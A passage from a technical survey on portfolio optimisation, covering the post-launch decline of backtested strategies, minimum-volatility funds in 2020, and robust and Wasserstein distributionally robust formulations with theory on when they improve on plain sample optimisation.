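Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, found a similar fall in a much larger sample of 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, using data from the asset manager that employs him. After he rescaled all returns to a volatility of 10% a year, the average return was 4.1% in the year before launch and 1.0% in the year after, giving Sharpe ratios of 0.41 and 0.10. This is a fall of about 76%, close to the 73% in the smaller study. His live returns do not deduct trading costs, so investors earned less.

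Stock indexes show the same drop. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2012 study of 370 indexes by the fund company Vanguard, in which 87% of the indexes beat the US market in backtests but only 51% did after launch. Their average return relative to the market fell from 12.25% a year in the five years before launch to −0.26% a year in the five years after.

These records of returns and Sharpe ratios show that designers choose strategies with flattering histories, but do not directly measure how far an optimiser underestimates risk. Funds designed to reduce risk provide a closer test.

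### Minimum-volatility funds in February and March 2020

MSCI, an index company, builds its minimum-volatility indexes by running an optimiser on a large group of shares, with limits on the weights. Funds that follow these indexes are among the few optimised low-risk portfolios with a public live record. When share prices fell sharply in February and March 2020 as the pandemic spread, the global minimum-volatility index did better than the market in both months, according to MSCI's *Factors in Focus*. MSCI staff later said that the strategy performed well from mid-February until the low point on about 23 March, then fell behind riskier shares in the rebound.

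Hargis, of the fund manager AllianceBernstein, noted in *Capturing the Ups and Downs in Coronavirus Equity Markets* that minimum-volatility shares beat the global index in the coronavirus sell-off but cushioned the fall less than in earlier sell-offs.

The S&P Low Volatility Index, which picks the least volatile members of the S&P 500 without using an optimiser, lost 13.4% in March, while the S&P 500 lost 12.5%, as Gulf Times' *Traders are dumping defensive quant ETFs in year of stock chaos* reports. In the last quarter of 2018, low-volatility funds had lost less than half as much as the market. The Brazilian version of the index beat its market by 6.4 percentage points in March, when that market lost 29.8%, according to Indexology Blog's *The S&P/B3 Low Volatility Index Celebrates Five Years of Outperforming Its Benchmark* (2020).

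These portfolios rely on calmer shares losing less when the market falls, and that pattern therefore mostly held in the crash. It held again in April 2025, when fears about tariffs unsettled markets and MSCI found that its minimum-volatility strategies beat the wider market. The size of the advantage was much less reliable than its direction. An investor relying on the 2018 experience would have expected the US index to fall by perhaps 6% in March 2020, but it fell by 13.4%.

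### Noise, changed markets and investors' reactions

A strategy can disappoint because its designer fitted noise, because the market changed, or because other investors reacted to the strategy. These causes need different remedies. More data reduce noise, for example, but do not help if the market has changed.

A rolling backtest can't separate noise from changes in the market, because the month it tests always comes after the months it uses. Reordering the data can separate them. Pafka and Kondor did this by putting alternate days into two samples, and Bailey and colleagues use a similar method with blocks of data. Each half contains blocks from across the whole history, so a strategy that wins on one half and fails on the other has probably benefited from luck. Neither method can show how investors would react to a new strategy, because nobody was trading it during those years.

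Live records reflect all three causes at once. Liu tried to separate them by comparing each strategy with the average of the others of its type, such as trend-following strategies. The median strategy lagged these peers by only about 0.8 percentage points in its first year, so most of the fall after launch affected whole types of strategy. The fall was more than four points larger for strategies launched just after their type had done unusually well than for those launched after it had done poorly.

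Liu attributes this to market conditions that did not last. Selection also contributes, because banks tend to launch strategies after a good run. A lucky period for a whole type of strategy can improve a backtest, just as a lucky year for one share can lead an optimiser to give it more weight.

Liu found less evidence that investors' reactions explain the fall in performance. Launching many strategies of one type in the same year did not, by itself, predict a larger average fall. But his data count launches, not the money invested, so he could have missed crowding in a few popular strategies.

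Christian Fieberg, Thorsten Poddig and Eduard Baitinger fitted 90 models for forecasting stock indexes on 150 months of data and checked how well their rankings held up. Good and bad models tended to stay that way, but the very best showed no significant persistence. In *Research uncovers new sources of financial model risk*, an article on Risk.net, Baitinger attributes this to a "buying-out effect", in which the most profitable models attract so much money that their advantage disappears. The optimizer's curse would produce the same pattern, though, because the highest scores tend to contain the most luck. Baitinger concedes that nobody has deliberately built overfitted models to see how they would rank later.

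Daníelsson's argument about risk models is even harder to test. He holds that market data depend on how participants behave, so statistics from calm years are a poor guide to a crisis. A risk model that many banks use can itself change prices. Before the 1998 crisis, banks' models did not account for the selling that the models would set off.

On this view, neither a longer calm record nor a better statistical method applied to it would have helped. A backtest that includes 1998 reflects the selling, but it cannot show how much of the fall in prices the selling caused, because there is no record of the same crisis without the risk models.

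March 2020 poses the same difficulty. By that February, shares in low-volatility funds were at their most expensive in at least a decade, after a long period of heavy inflows. Gulf Times attributes the unusual losses to indiscriminate selling and falling interest rates, and crowding may have made the selling worse. But the Brazilian and global indices held up better that month, and one crash is not enough to tell whether the US index suffered from its popularity or from the particular shares it held.

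## How robust and distributionally robust formulations change the problem

Plain optimisation treats the figures in the sample as exact. Robust methods replace them with a set of plausible values and choose the portfolio that does best under the least favourable one. In the most common versions, the worst-case figure equals the sample figure plus a penalty that grows with the size of the weights.

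### Uncertain expected returns

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998) laid the groundwork by requiring a solution to satisfy its constraints for every value of the data in a stated set. It focused particularly on ellipsoids, which are balls stretched along some directions. Goldfarb and Iyengar's *Robust portfolio selection problems* (2003) applied the idea to portfolios, to make the optimal portfolio less sensitive to estimation errors. In their slides, *Robust Portfolio Selection*, they construct the sets with linear regression and solve the problems with second-order cone programming, an extension of linear programming.

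The simplest case treats only the expected returns as uncertain. Let m be the estimated average returns, S a matrix describing how large the errors in m may be and how they move together, and κ the size of the ellipsoid. The set contains every vector m + d whose error d satisfies dᵀS⁻¹d ≤ κ². The worst case takes three steps:

1. If the error is d, the portfolio's expected return is x·m + x·d.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, x·d is never below −κ√(xᵀSx).
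3. The error d = −κSx/√(xᵀSx) lies in the set and reaches that bound.

The worst-case expected return is therefore x·m − κ√(xᵀSx). An investor who requires a return R now needs this figure, rather than x·m, to be at least R.

In DeMiguel and colleagues' two-asset example, the plain formula gave weights of 635% and −535% from estimated returns of 9% for A and 8% for B. If the set is a ball with a radius of one percentage point, the penalty in percentage points is the Euclidean length of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).

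| | Half in each | All in A | 635% in A, −535% in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated return | 8.50% | 9.00% | 14.35% |
| Length of the weights | 0.71 | 1.00 | 8.30 |
| Worst-case return | 7.79% | 8.00% | 6.05% |

The worst case for the extreme portfolio is a return of 8.24% on A and 8.64% on B, which reverses their estimated ranking. That portfolio looks the best of the three on the estimates but is the worst once the investor allows for an error of one point.

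The effect of the penalty depends on the ellipsoid's shape as well as its size. A natural choice for S is the covariance matrix of the returns divided by T, because it describes the sampling errors of the average returns. The penalty is then κ times the standard error of the portfolio's average return, so it is proportional to the portfolio's volatility. A mean-variance investor who adds this penalty becomes more cautious but still judges portfolios only by estimated return and volatility, so the chosen portfolio stays on the same estimated frontier of return and risk.

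In the two-asset example, each asset has 20% volatility and their correlation is 0.99. With ten years of data, the standard error is about 6.3 percentage points for each average return but only 0.9 for the difference between them. The covariance-shaped ellipsoid therefore allows large errors that move both returns together but only small errors in the difference, which produces the extreme weights.

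The set can also give each expected return its own interval, m_i plus or minus γ_i. The worst-case return is then x·m minus the sum of γ_i|x_i|. Without short selling, this is the same as subtracting γ_i from each estimate before optimising.

El Karoui and colleagues arrive at a similar term without considering a worst case. They limit the sampling variances of the portfolio's estimated return and estimated ES. The first variance is xᵀΣ̂x/T, where Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix, and limiting it approximately caps the chance of a large error in the estimated return. For example, the estimated return must have a standard error of at most t/1.96 to be within t of the true return with 95% probability. They describe their aim as better average performance, whereas robust optimisation aims at better worst-case performance.

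### Sets of distributions: moments and divergences

ES depends on the whole distribution of returns, so an investor who minimises it needs more than a range for the averages. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest risk across the distributions in an ambiguity set. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order when demand is uncertain. They want this set to be large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude absurd distributions that would make every decision overcautious.

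Moment sets contain every distribution with a given mean and covariance matrix. For a portfolio with mean return μ and standard deviation σ, suppose the worst 1 − β of cases have an average loss z above the mean loss. The other cases must average (1 − β)z/β below it, so the variance is at least (1 − β)z²/β. It follows that z is at most σ√(β/(1 − β)), and the worst-case ES is

−μ + σ√(β/(1 − β)).

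At the 95% level, the multiplier of σ is 4.36, compared with 2.06 for a normal distribution. The worst case is severe, but the sample's tail no longer affects the choice of portfolio. An investor who assumes equal means and uses the sample covariance matrix still gets the plain minimum-variance portfolio, which exploits noise in that matrix. More data would not shrink the set to the true distribution, because many distributions share the same mean and covariance. *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* (Pflug and Pohl, 2017) describes sets that let the mean and covariance vary within bounds, which allows for sampling error in them.

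Divergence sets contain the distributions whose probabilities differ only moderately from those of a reference distribution. The best-known measure of this difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy. If the reference gives each of T scenarios the probability 1/T and another distribution gives them q_1, …, q_T, the divergence is the sum of q_t × log(T × q_t), which is zero when the probabilities agree.

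For the half-and-half portfolio on the ten invented weeks, raising the probability of each of the two worst weeks from 10% to 15% and lowering the other eight to 8.75% gives a divergence of 0.028. The ES at the 80% level rises from 2.75% to 3.125%, because the 3.5% loss now fills three quarters of the tail. Reweighting can't push the ES above 3.5%, because it can't add a loss larger than those in the sample.

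Such a set cannot contain the true distribution if returns are continuously distributed, because the divergence above is infinite for any distribution that puts probability outside the T scenarios. Some authors swap the roles of the two distributions, but the divergence is then infinite for any distribution that gives a scenario zero probability, and a continuous distribution gives every exact return vector zero probability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that a Kullback-Leibler ball around the sample contains a continuous true distribution with probability zero, whatever the ball's radius.

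This rules out one way to obtain a guarantee, though not every way. The problem also disappears if the ball is centred on a fitted continuous distribution, such as a normal one, but the investor then depends on having chosen the right family. With a Kullback-Leibler ball, a robust VaR limit is an ordinary VaR limit with a smaller permitted probability of exceeding it.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. A transport plan specifies how much probability moves from each point to each other point, and its average distance is the sum of the amounts moved, each multiplied by the distance it travels. Formally, a plan is a joint distribution of r and r′ in which r follows the first distribution and r′ the second, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average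 of ‖r − r′‖ over all such plans.

The investor must choose how to measure the distance between two return vectors. One choice is the sum of the absolute changes in the assets' returns. Under this measure, lowering A's return in week 7 of the invented data from −6% to −8% moves a probability of 0.1 by two percentage points, so the new distribution is 0.2 percentage points from the sample. This change raises the half-and-half portfolio's loss in that week from 3.5% to 4.5% and its ES at 80% from 2.75% to 3.25%.

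A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a given radius of the sample. Unlike a Kullback-Leibler ball, it can include continuous distributions and distributions with losses worse than any in the record. Pflug and Pohl add that the sample converges to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance as T grows, provided that average returns are finite, but does not converge in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

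### The worst case as a penalty on the weights

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn minimise the average loss plus λ times the ES, where λ sets the investor's aversion to risk. With Rockafellar and Uryasev's trial threshold α, the cost of scenario r is

−x·r + λ × [α + max(−x·r − α, 0) / (1 − β)].

Averaging this cost over the T scenarios and minimising over α gives the sample objective. The worst case over a ball of radius ε follows in five steps:

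1. When the portfolio's return falls by one point, the cost rises by 1 if the loss is below α and by 1 + λ/(1 − β) if the loss is above it. The second figure is the steepest slope.
2. Moving a return vector by a distance d changes the portfolio's return by at most d × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is a norm, a measure of the size of the weights. If the distance is the sum of absolute changes, ‖x‖ is the largest absolute weight, because the most harmful way to use up the distance is to lower the return of the asset with the largest holding.
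3. Every distribution in the ball is the result of moving the sample's probability by an average distance of at most ε. The average cost therefore rises by at most ε × (1 + λ/(1 − β)) × ‖x‖.
4. Some distributions in the ball reach this bound or come as close to it as one likes. They lower the largest holding's return in scenarios where the loss is above α.
5. The extra term does not contain α, so minimising over α still yields the sample ES.

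The result is

worst case = sample average loss + λ × sample ES + ε × (1 + λ/(1 − β)) × ‖x‖.

The formula is exact if returns can take any value, and gives an upper bound if the investor rules some values out. For ES alone, the constant is 1/(1 − β). Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, prove the same kind of formula for a broad class of risk measures. For the mean loss plus γ standard deviations, with a distance based on squared changes, the constant is √(1 + γ²).

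Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's numerical example uses ten assets, a tail fraction 1 − β of 20%, and a λ of 10, so the constant is 1 + 10/0.2 = 51. A radius of 0.01 lets the ten yearly returns move by a combined one percentage point on average. The largest weight is 0.1 in the equal-weight portfolio and 1 in a single asset, so the penalties are 0.051 and 0.51. Because the objective multiplies ES by 10, these penalties amount to raising ES by about half a percentage point for equal weights and five for the single asset.

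The way the investor measures distance decides which portfolios the penalty favours. The table uses the same ten assets, constant and radius.

| Distance between two return vectors | Norm of the weights | Penalty for equal weights | Penalty for one asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | Largest absolute weight | 0.051 | 0.51 |
| Euclidean length of the change | Euclidean length of the weights | 0.161 | 0.51 |
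| Largest single change | Sum of the absolute weights | 0.51 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the penalty is the same for every portfolio without short positions. An investor who cannot sell short and uses that distance therefore gets the same portfolio as with plain optimisation, however large the radius, but a higher reported risk.

The problem remains easy to solve. For ES with the first distance, the linear programme for plain optimisation needs one more variable, M, which stands for the largest weight:

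minimise α + [1 / ((1 − β)T)] × Σₜ u_t + [ε / (1 − β)] × M

subject to the earlier constraints, and −M ≤ xᵢ ≤ M for every asset i.

Pflug and Pohl compare a programme of this kind with the more general one of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. For a mean-plus-ES problem with ten assets and 250 scenarios, they count 260 inequality constraints in the first form and 10,500 in the second. The general form is useful when the investor wants to include limits on possible returns, for example that no share can lose more than its whole value.

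On the ten invented weeks, with no required return and an ES level of 80%, the penalty is five times the radius times the largest weight. These are the optimal portfolios:

| Radius, in percentage points | Share in A | Sample ES | Worst-case ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/9 | 2.06% | 2.06% |
| 0.05 | 1/9 | 2.06% | 2.28% |
| 0.5 | 3/8 | 2.19% | 3.75% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2.75% | 5.25% |

The share in A jumps from 1/9 to 3/8 at a radius of 0.1 and from 3/8 to 1/2 at 0.9. Between those radii, the portfolio is less sensitive to returns in single weeks. If B had gained 1% in week 8 instead of losing 2%, the plain minimum-ES portfolio would have held no A, but the robust one would still have held 3/8. This stability does not make the portfolio better or show that the penalty lowers true risk.

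### The certificate

The minimised worst-case figure also serves as a certificate, meaning an upper bound on the portfolio's true risk that is computed from the sample and holds with a stated probability. If the true distribution lies in the ball, the true risk of any portfolio is at most its worst-case risk over the ball. Because this bound holds for all portfolios at once, it still holds for the one the optimiser chooses. If the ball contains the true distribution in at least 95% of the samples that the market might have produced, the certificate is valid in at least 95% of them.

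An in-sample ES has no such protection. However, the certificate is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and with a large ball it may be far above the true risk.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's guarantee requires the scenarios to be independent draws from the same unchanging distribution that generates the future returns. It also requires light tails, meaning that the average of exp(‖r‖^a) is finite for some a above 1. Normal returns satisfy this, but returns with the tail exponents of 3 to 5 that Bouchaud and Potters report for assets do not, unless the investor assumes a cap on returns. Volatility also rises and falls in spells, so daily returns are not independent. The stated probability therefore holds within the model, but an investor cannot rely on it in actual markets.

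The required radius shrinks as scenarios accumulate, but slowly. With three or more assets and enough scenarios, it is

ε = [log(c₁/δ) / (c₂T)]^(1/N),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of assets and on the tails. Halving the radius takes 2^N times as much data, or 1,024 times as much for ten assets. The formula is slow because it asks the ball to contain the entire joint distribution of returns, while the investor only needs a bound on the risk of the portfolios.

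Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give three reasons why this radius is too cautious in practice. The constants make the ball larger than necessary, the certificate can hold even when the truth lies outside the ball, and the formula ignores the data. They recommend choosing the radius by resampling:

1. Draw many new samples of T scenarios from the original ones, with replacement. Each leaves out about a third of the original scenarios.
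2. For each new sample and each candidate radius, find the robust portfolio and its certificate, and measure the portfolio's risk on the scenarios left out.
3. Choose the smallest radius at which the certificate is above the measured risk in, for example, 90% of the new samples.

In their simulations, radii chosen from the data shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the radius took four times as much data. But the proof covers only the radius given by the formula, not one fitted to the sample.

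Hai and Nam (2023), in *Robust Wasserstein Optimization and its Application in Mean-CVaR*, also obtain a radius proportional to 1/√T, but they look for the smallest ball that, with a chosen confidence, contains some distribution under which the truly best portfolio would be optimal. This protects the choice of portfolio but does not guarantee a bound on its risk. They use Euclidean distance and also apply the worst case to the required return, so the portfolio's average return must exceed the requirement by the radius times the length of the weight vector. A ball-shaped set of expected returns gives the same penalty.

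### Links to shrinkage and limits on weights

Many of these penalties were in use under other names. Take an investor who minimises the standard deviation instead of ES. By Pflug and colleagues' theorem, the worst-case standard deviation over a Wasserstein ball based on squared distances is σ(x) + ε‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the weights adding up to 1, shows that the optimal weights satisfy

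(Σ̂ + cI)x = a constant vector, with c = ε × σ(x)/‖x‖,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the condition for a minimum-variance portfolio after adding c to every asset's variance. Multiplying a covariance matrix by a positive number does not change the minimum-variance weights, so the result is the same as linear shrinkage towards uncorrelated assets of equal variance.

Shrinkage has the most effect on the mixes of assets that look safest. At an N/T of 0.4, mixes with a true variance of 1 had sample variances from about 0.14 to 2.7, a ratio of nearly 20. Adding c = 1 changes the range to about 1.14 to 3.7 and cuts the ratio to about 3.2. The optimiser then puts much less extra weight on mixes that look safe by chance.

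A ban on short selling has a related effect. In 2003, Jagannathan and Ma proved that the minimum-variance portfolio under the ban is the same one you would get by allowing short selling and adjusting the covariance matrix. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) describes this as shrinkage induced by the constraint.

Suppose A has a sample variance of 1, B has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 1.5. The unrestricted minimum-variance portfolio holds 125% in A and −25% in B, whereas the long-only one holds only A. The adjustment lowers the covariance from 1.5 to 1 and B's variance from 4 to 3, and with those figures the unrestricted portfolio also holds only A. Banning short sales is therefore equivalent to deciding that B's high covariance was partly an error, which is reasonable if it came from noise and wrong if it was real.

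A ban on short selling is also a limiting case of a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. That sum equals 1 for a long-only portfolio and is larger for any portfolio with short positions. An investor who may sell short, minimises ES and measures distance by the largest single change therefore stops selling short once the radius is large enough, and increasing the radius further does not change the portfolio.

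### Removing the boundary for Expected Shortfall

With unlimited short selling, the sample ES may have no minimum because of false arbitrage. Papp, Caccioli and Kondor (2016), in *Bias-variance trade-off in portfolio optimization under Expected Shortfall with ℓ2 regularization*, add a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the ES. The ES changes only in proportion to position size, while the squared penalty grows faster, so a minimum exists for any positive multiple. They also note that the penalty can be read as an allowance for the price impact of selling the portfolio later.

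The penalty from a Wasserstein ball is a norm rather than a square, so it grows at the same rate as the apparent gain from false arbitrage. If the radius is too small, there may still be no minimum. In the four invented weeks in which A always beat B, putting w times the money in A, where w is at least 0.5, gives a largest loss of 3 − w per cent. With the first distance and a radius of ε points, the worst-case ES at 75% is 3 − w + 4εw. This falls without limit as w rises if the radius is below 0.25 points. Above 0.25, the optimal portfolio is equal weights.

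A weak squared penalty always gives a finite answer, but the answer may not be sensible. With a multiple of 0.01 on the same four weeks, the optimal portfolio has 2,550% of the money in A.

For large portfolios, Papp and colleagues calculate that the squared penalty allows about four times as many assets for the same number of scenarios and the same error. At the 97.5% level, limiting the error to 5% would then take about 18 scenarios per asset instead of 72. For 100 shares, that is seven years of daily data instead of 29. With more assets than that for the same data, the penalty determines the portfolio and the data hardly matter. The calculation again assumes identical assets, which suits a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality, so the gain is likely to be smaller for assets that differ.

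### Equal weights as the radius grows

Pflug and colleagues proved that the robust portfolio approaches the equal-weight portfolio as the radius increases. Among all weights that add up to 1, equal weights have the smallest norm, whether the norm is the largest weight or the Euclidean length. As the radius grows, the difference between two portfolios' sample risks stays fixed, but the difference between their penalties grows in proportion to the radius and eventually outweighs it. For ES with the first distance, equal weights become exactly optimal at a finite radius. For the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation, the portfolio approaches equal weights but does not seem to reach them.

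Their numerical example has seven indices covering US, European, Japanese and Chinese shares, US Treasury bonds, gold and property, with 151 weekly returns from 2007 to 2010. For ES, the optimal portfolio was equally weighted from a radius of 0.026 onwards, which lets the seven weekly returns move by a combined 2.6 percentage points on average. Their general formula guarantees equal weights only from a radius of 0.0734.

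*Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximisation* (Carassus and Wiesel, 2025) extends the idea to investors who maximise expected utility, again under high ambiguity.

Pflug and colleagues suggest that the result explains why equal weights do so well in backtests like those of DeMiguel and colleagues, where the optimisers worked from inaccurate models. They do not recommend equal weights in general. Their explanation is plausible but does not follow from the theorem, which establishes what an investor should hold if the ambiguity is large. Equal weights can also do well because the assets are similar.

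The limit also depends on how the investor measures distance. The distances above treat a one-point error as equally likely in a bond fund's return and in a volatile share's. If the investor instead divides each asset's change by its volatility before adding the changes up, the norm is the largest product of weight and volatility, and the limit is a portfolio with weights inversely proportional to volatility. If the distance uses the full covariance matrix, as in the covariance-shaped ellipsoid, the limit is the minimum-variance portfolio for that matrix.

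Noguer i Alonso derives two matching results from Bayesian reasoning. An investor whose beliefs treat all assets alike should hold equal weights, and one whose beliefs treat them alike after adjusting for known volatilities should hold inverse-volatility weights. In both approaches, equal weighting reflects a judgement, made without using the sample, that the assets are interchangeable.

A different ambiguity set can reverse the conclusion. Pflug and Pohl consider an investor who knows the distribution of each asset's return but is unsure how the returns depend on one another. As this uncertainty grows, the robust portfolio becomes more concentrated. In the worst case, the assets have their bad weeks together, so diversification no longer helps and a long-only portfolio's ES is the weighted average of the assets' separate ES figures. In the ten invented weeks, those figures are 5% for A and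 2.5% for B at the 80% level. The half-and-half portfolio's worst-case ES is 3.75%, so the robust choice is to put everything in B.

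## What theory says about whether worst-case formulations improve results

Distributionally robust optimisation might give an investor a risk figure that doesn't understate the risk, a better portfolio, or both. Its certificate is an upper bound on out-of-sample risk, so it supports only the risk figure. Even a poor portfolio can have a valid certificate, and every portfolio has one if the radius of the ambiguity set is large enough.

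Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn would ideally find the portfolio with the lowest true (out-of-sample) risk, but nobody can calculate that risk without knowing the true distribution of returns. They therefore aim for a low certificate, an upper bound on the true risk that holds with high probability. Whether the portfolio itself improves depends on its optimality gap, which is its true risk minus the lowest true risk available.

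### When robust and plain optimisation choose the same portfolio

The penalty from a Wasserstein ball is its radius times the maximum rise in loss per unit of change in returns. If that maximum is the same for every portfolio, the penalty doesn't change their ranking, so the optimiser chooses the same portfolio whatever the radius.

For example, a long-only investor might measure distance by the largest single change in returns. On the ten invented weeks, a radius of 0.1 percentage points then adds 0.5 points to every portfolio's 80% ES. The investor still puts one ninth of the money in A, but the reported ES rises from 2.06% to 2.56%.

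The same can happen outside finance. Suppose a shop orders stock before it knows the demand, and unsold stock is worthless. If demand falls by one unit, the shop loses at most the price of one unit, however much it ordered. The robust formulation therefore leads to the same order as the plain one, provided the ball places no limits on possible demand.

In another case, the risk measure is volatility and the investor scales distances by the sample covariance matrix. The worst-case volatility is then the in-sample volatility times one plus the radius. For 100 shares, 250 days of data and a true minimum volatility of 10%, a radius of two thirds raises the reported figure from 7.7% to 12.9%. This matches the portfolio's true volatility, which is still 2.9 points above the minimum.

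### Long records favour plain optimisation

In most other cases, the penalty changes the portfolio. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that with enough data this change cannot help in general.

A two-asset example shows why. Suppose the minimum-variance portfolio has 60% in A, and the penalty pulls the weights towards 50%. The extra variance from a wrong weight is proportional to the squared error in the weight. With a long record, suppose the plain optimiser picks 61% or 59% with equal probability, so the squared error is 1 either way. A penalty that moves the weight 5% of the way to 50% gives 60.45% or 58.55%, with squared errors of 0.20 and 2.10. The average squared error rises to 1.15, so the extra variance is higher on average, and it also varies more from sample to sample.

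Lam's general argument has the same structure. With T scenarios, the error in the chosen weights is approximately a random sampling error, of size proportional to 1/√T, plus the radius times a fixed shift. Squaring the sum gives three terms:

- the squared sampling error, which plain optimisation has too;
- the squared shift, which is never negative;
- a cross term, which averages zero for any given size of the sampling error and so only adds variability.

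If the radius shrinks faster than 1/√T, the shift becomes negligible and the two methods perform alike. If it shrinks more slowly, the shift dominates and the robust portfolio is worse. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the robust portfolio's gap is larger on average and more variable. In the limit, plain optimisation is therefore at least as good for anyone who prefers small gaps and dislikes uncertainty about their size. The theorem covers Wasserstein balls and penalties on the weights. It also covers divergence balls if the square root of the radius is used in place of the radius.

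The conditions are demanding. The scenarios must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and the problem must be smooth. As T grows, the number of assets must stay fixed and the radius must shrink to zero. Lam also allows limits on the weights, as long as the chosen portfolio is almost certain to reach the same limits as the truly best one. A long-only investor choosing among 100 shares with a year of data is unlikely to meet that condition, because which shares get a weight of zero depends on chance.

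Lam's result also requires the penalty to pull the weights away from the truly best portfolio. If the best weight in A were 50%, a pull towards equal weights would reduce every error, whichever side of 50% the sample put the weight. Lam leaves the comparison with plain optimisation open in this case. A penalty that favours equal weights can therefore beat plain optimisation even with long records if equal weights are nearly right, but the investor would have to know that from a source other than the sample.

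### Beating plain optimisation with best-case models

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) seem to contradict Lam. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, published in *Operations Research* in 2025, they prove that some other model almost always beats sample average approximation (SAA) when T is finite. But that model may have to be a best-case model, which chooses the decision that does best under the most favourable distribution near the sample.

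Plain optimisation, worst-case models and best-case models can all be described with one parameter, which is zero for plain optimisation, positive for worst-case models and negative for best-case ones. The average out-of-sample reward is a smooth function of this parameter, and its slope at zero is generally not zero, so moving the parameter slightly in one direction raises the reward. The investor does not know which direction, because the slope depends on the unknown true distribution of returns.

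A simple rule applies to one family of problems, including the one faced by a mean-variance investor who knows the covariances and estimates only the average returns. If there is a single weight to choose, a small amount of worst-case protection helps when it makes the chosen weight vary less from sample to sample. Otherwise, a best-case model helps.

The possible gain is small and shrinks in proportion to 1/T², so doubling the data cuts it to about a quarter but only halves the loss from estimation error. The gain is therefore consistent with Lam's theorem, which concerns the leading part of the gap, of size 1/T, as T grows. Gotoh and colleagues illustrate the gain with a shop that buys at 9, sells at 10 and has seen 30 past values of demand. Over 5,000 simulated histories, plain optimisation earned 189 on average, and no worst-case model did better. The most profitable best-case model earned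 193, about 2% more.

That gain came with greater sensitivity to model error, defined as the rate at which the expected reward falls as the distribution moves adversely away from the sample. For divergence sets, this sensitivity is proportional to the variance of the reward. It increases with small moves towards best-case models and decreases with small moves towards worst-case ones.

The correct sign of the parameter was also hard to estimate from the data. Gotoh and colleagues resampled each history to estimate the best parameter. Over 500 trials, the estimate had the correct sign in 49% with 15 observations, no better than chance, and in 88% with 30. The proofs assume a smooth reward and no limits on the decision, so they do not directly cover a ban on short selling. The shop example still behaved as predicted, although it did not meet the smoothness condition.

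### Short records and large portfolios

The two-asset example also shows when a penalty is worth having. Suppose the best weight in A is still 60% and the penalty still pulls towards 50%, but the sampling error is larger. If the penalty moves the estimated weight a fraction s of the way to 50%, the average squared error is (1 − s)² × (sampling error)² + s² × 10², where the first term is the remaining variance and the second is the squared bias.

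| Sampling error, in points | Squared error, plain | Best fraction s | Squared error at the best s | Squared error at s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 25 |
| 5 | 25 | 20% | 20 | 31 |
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 400 | 80% | 80 | 125 |

When the error is smallest, even the ideal penalty removes only 1% of the loss, and a heavy penalty makes the loss much larger. When the error is largest, the ideal penalty removes 80% of the loss, and a badly chosen one still removes more than two thirds. Lam's theorem describes the top of the table, where T is large.

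According to the formulas of Bouchaud and Potters, a minimum-variance portfolio of 100 shares chosen on 250 days of data has a true variance about 67% above the minimum possible. For ten assets and 2,500 days, the excess is about 0.4%, which leaves almost nothing to improve. Lam lists small samples, high dimensions and some non-smooth problems as exceptions to the theorem. In those non-smooth problems, a divergence ball can make the gap to the true optimum shrink faster as data accumulate.

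Theory for this regime is less complete. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2022) analyses robust estimators, and how to tune their radius, when the number of unknowns is of the same order as the sample size or larger. It covers statistical estimation, not portfolios, but the two problems are closely related through the regression argument for minimum-variance weights. For Expected Shortfall, Papp and colleagues calculated that a penalty on squared weights allowed about four times as many assets for the same data and error.

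Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, give a different argument for a small amount of robustness. With a divergence penalty, the worst-case expected reward is approximately the sample mean of the reward minus a multiple of its variance. They prove that, for large samples, raising the robustness parameter δ slightly above zero lowers the out-of-sample variance in proportion to δ, while directly reducing the mean only in proportion to δ². A further effect, proportional to δ/T, can raise or lower the mean. A small amount of robustness therefore reduces the variance by much more than it changes the mean.

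They tested the idea on ten US industry portfolios with only 50 months of returns, keeping every weight between −100% and 100%. They estimated by resampling that δ = 3 cut the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and lowered expected utility by 0.07%. That loss is less trivial than it sounds. Utility in this set-up is close to −1 for small returns, so the loss is equivalent to roughly 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or 0.8 a year.

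Lam objects that an investor who cares about variance should include it in the objective from the start. This objection has force in the experiment, where the investor's risk-aversion parameter was only 1. For monthly returns of a few per cent, δ = 3 is roughly the same as raising that parameter to 4, so much of the benefit may come from making a bold investor more cautious. An investor who already minimises variance or ES has less to gain. The argument for robustness also concerns the variance of the reward, so it does not establish that robustness reduces errors in the weights when there are many assets and few scenarios.

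### Is the worst case too cautious?

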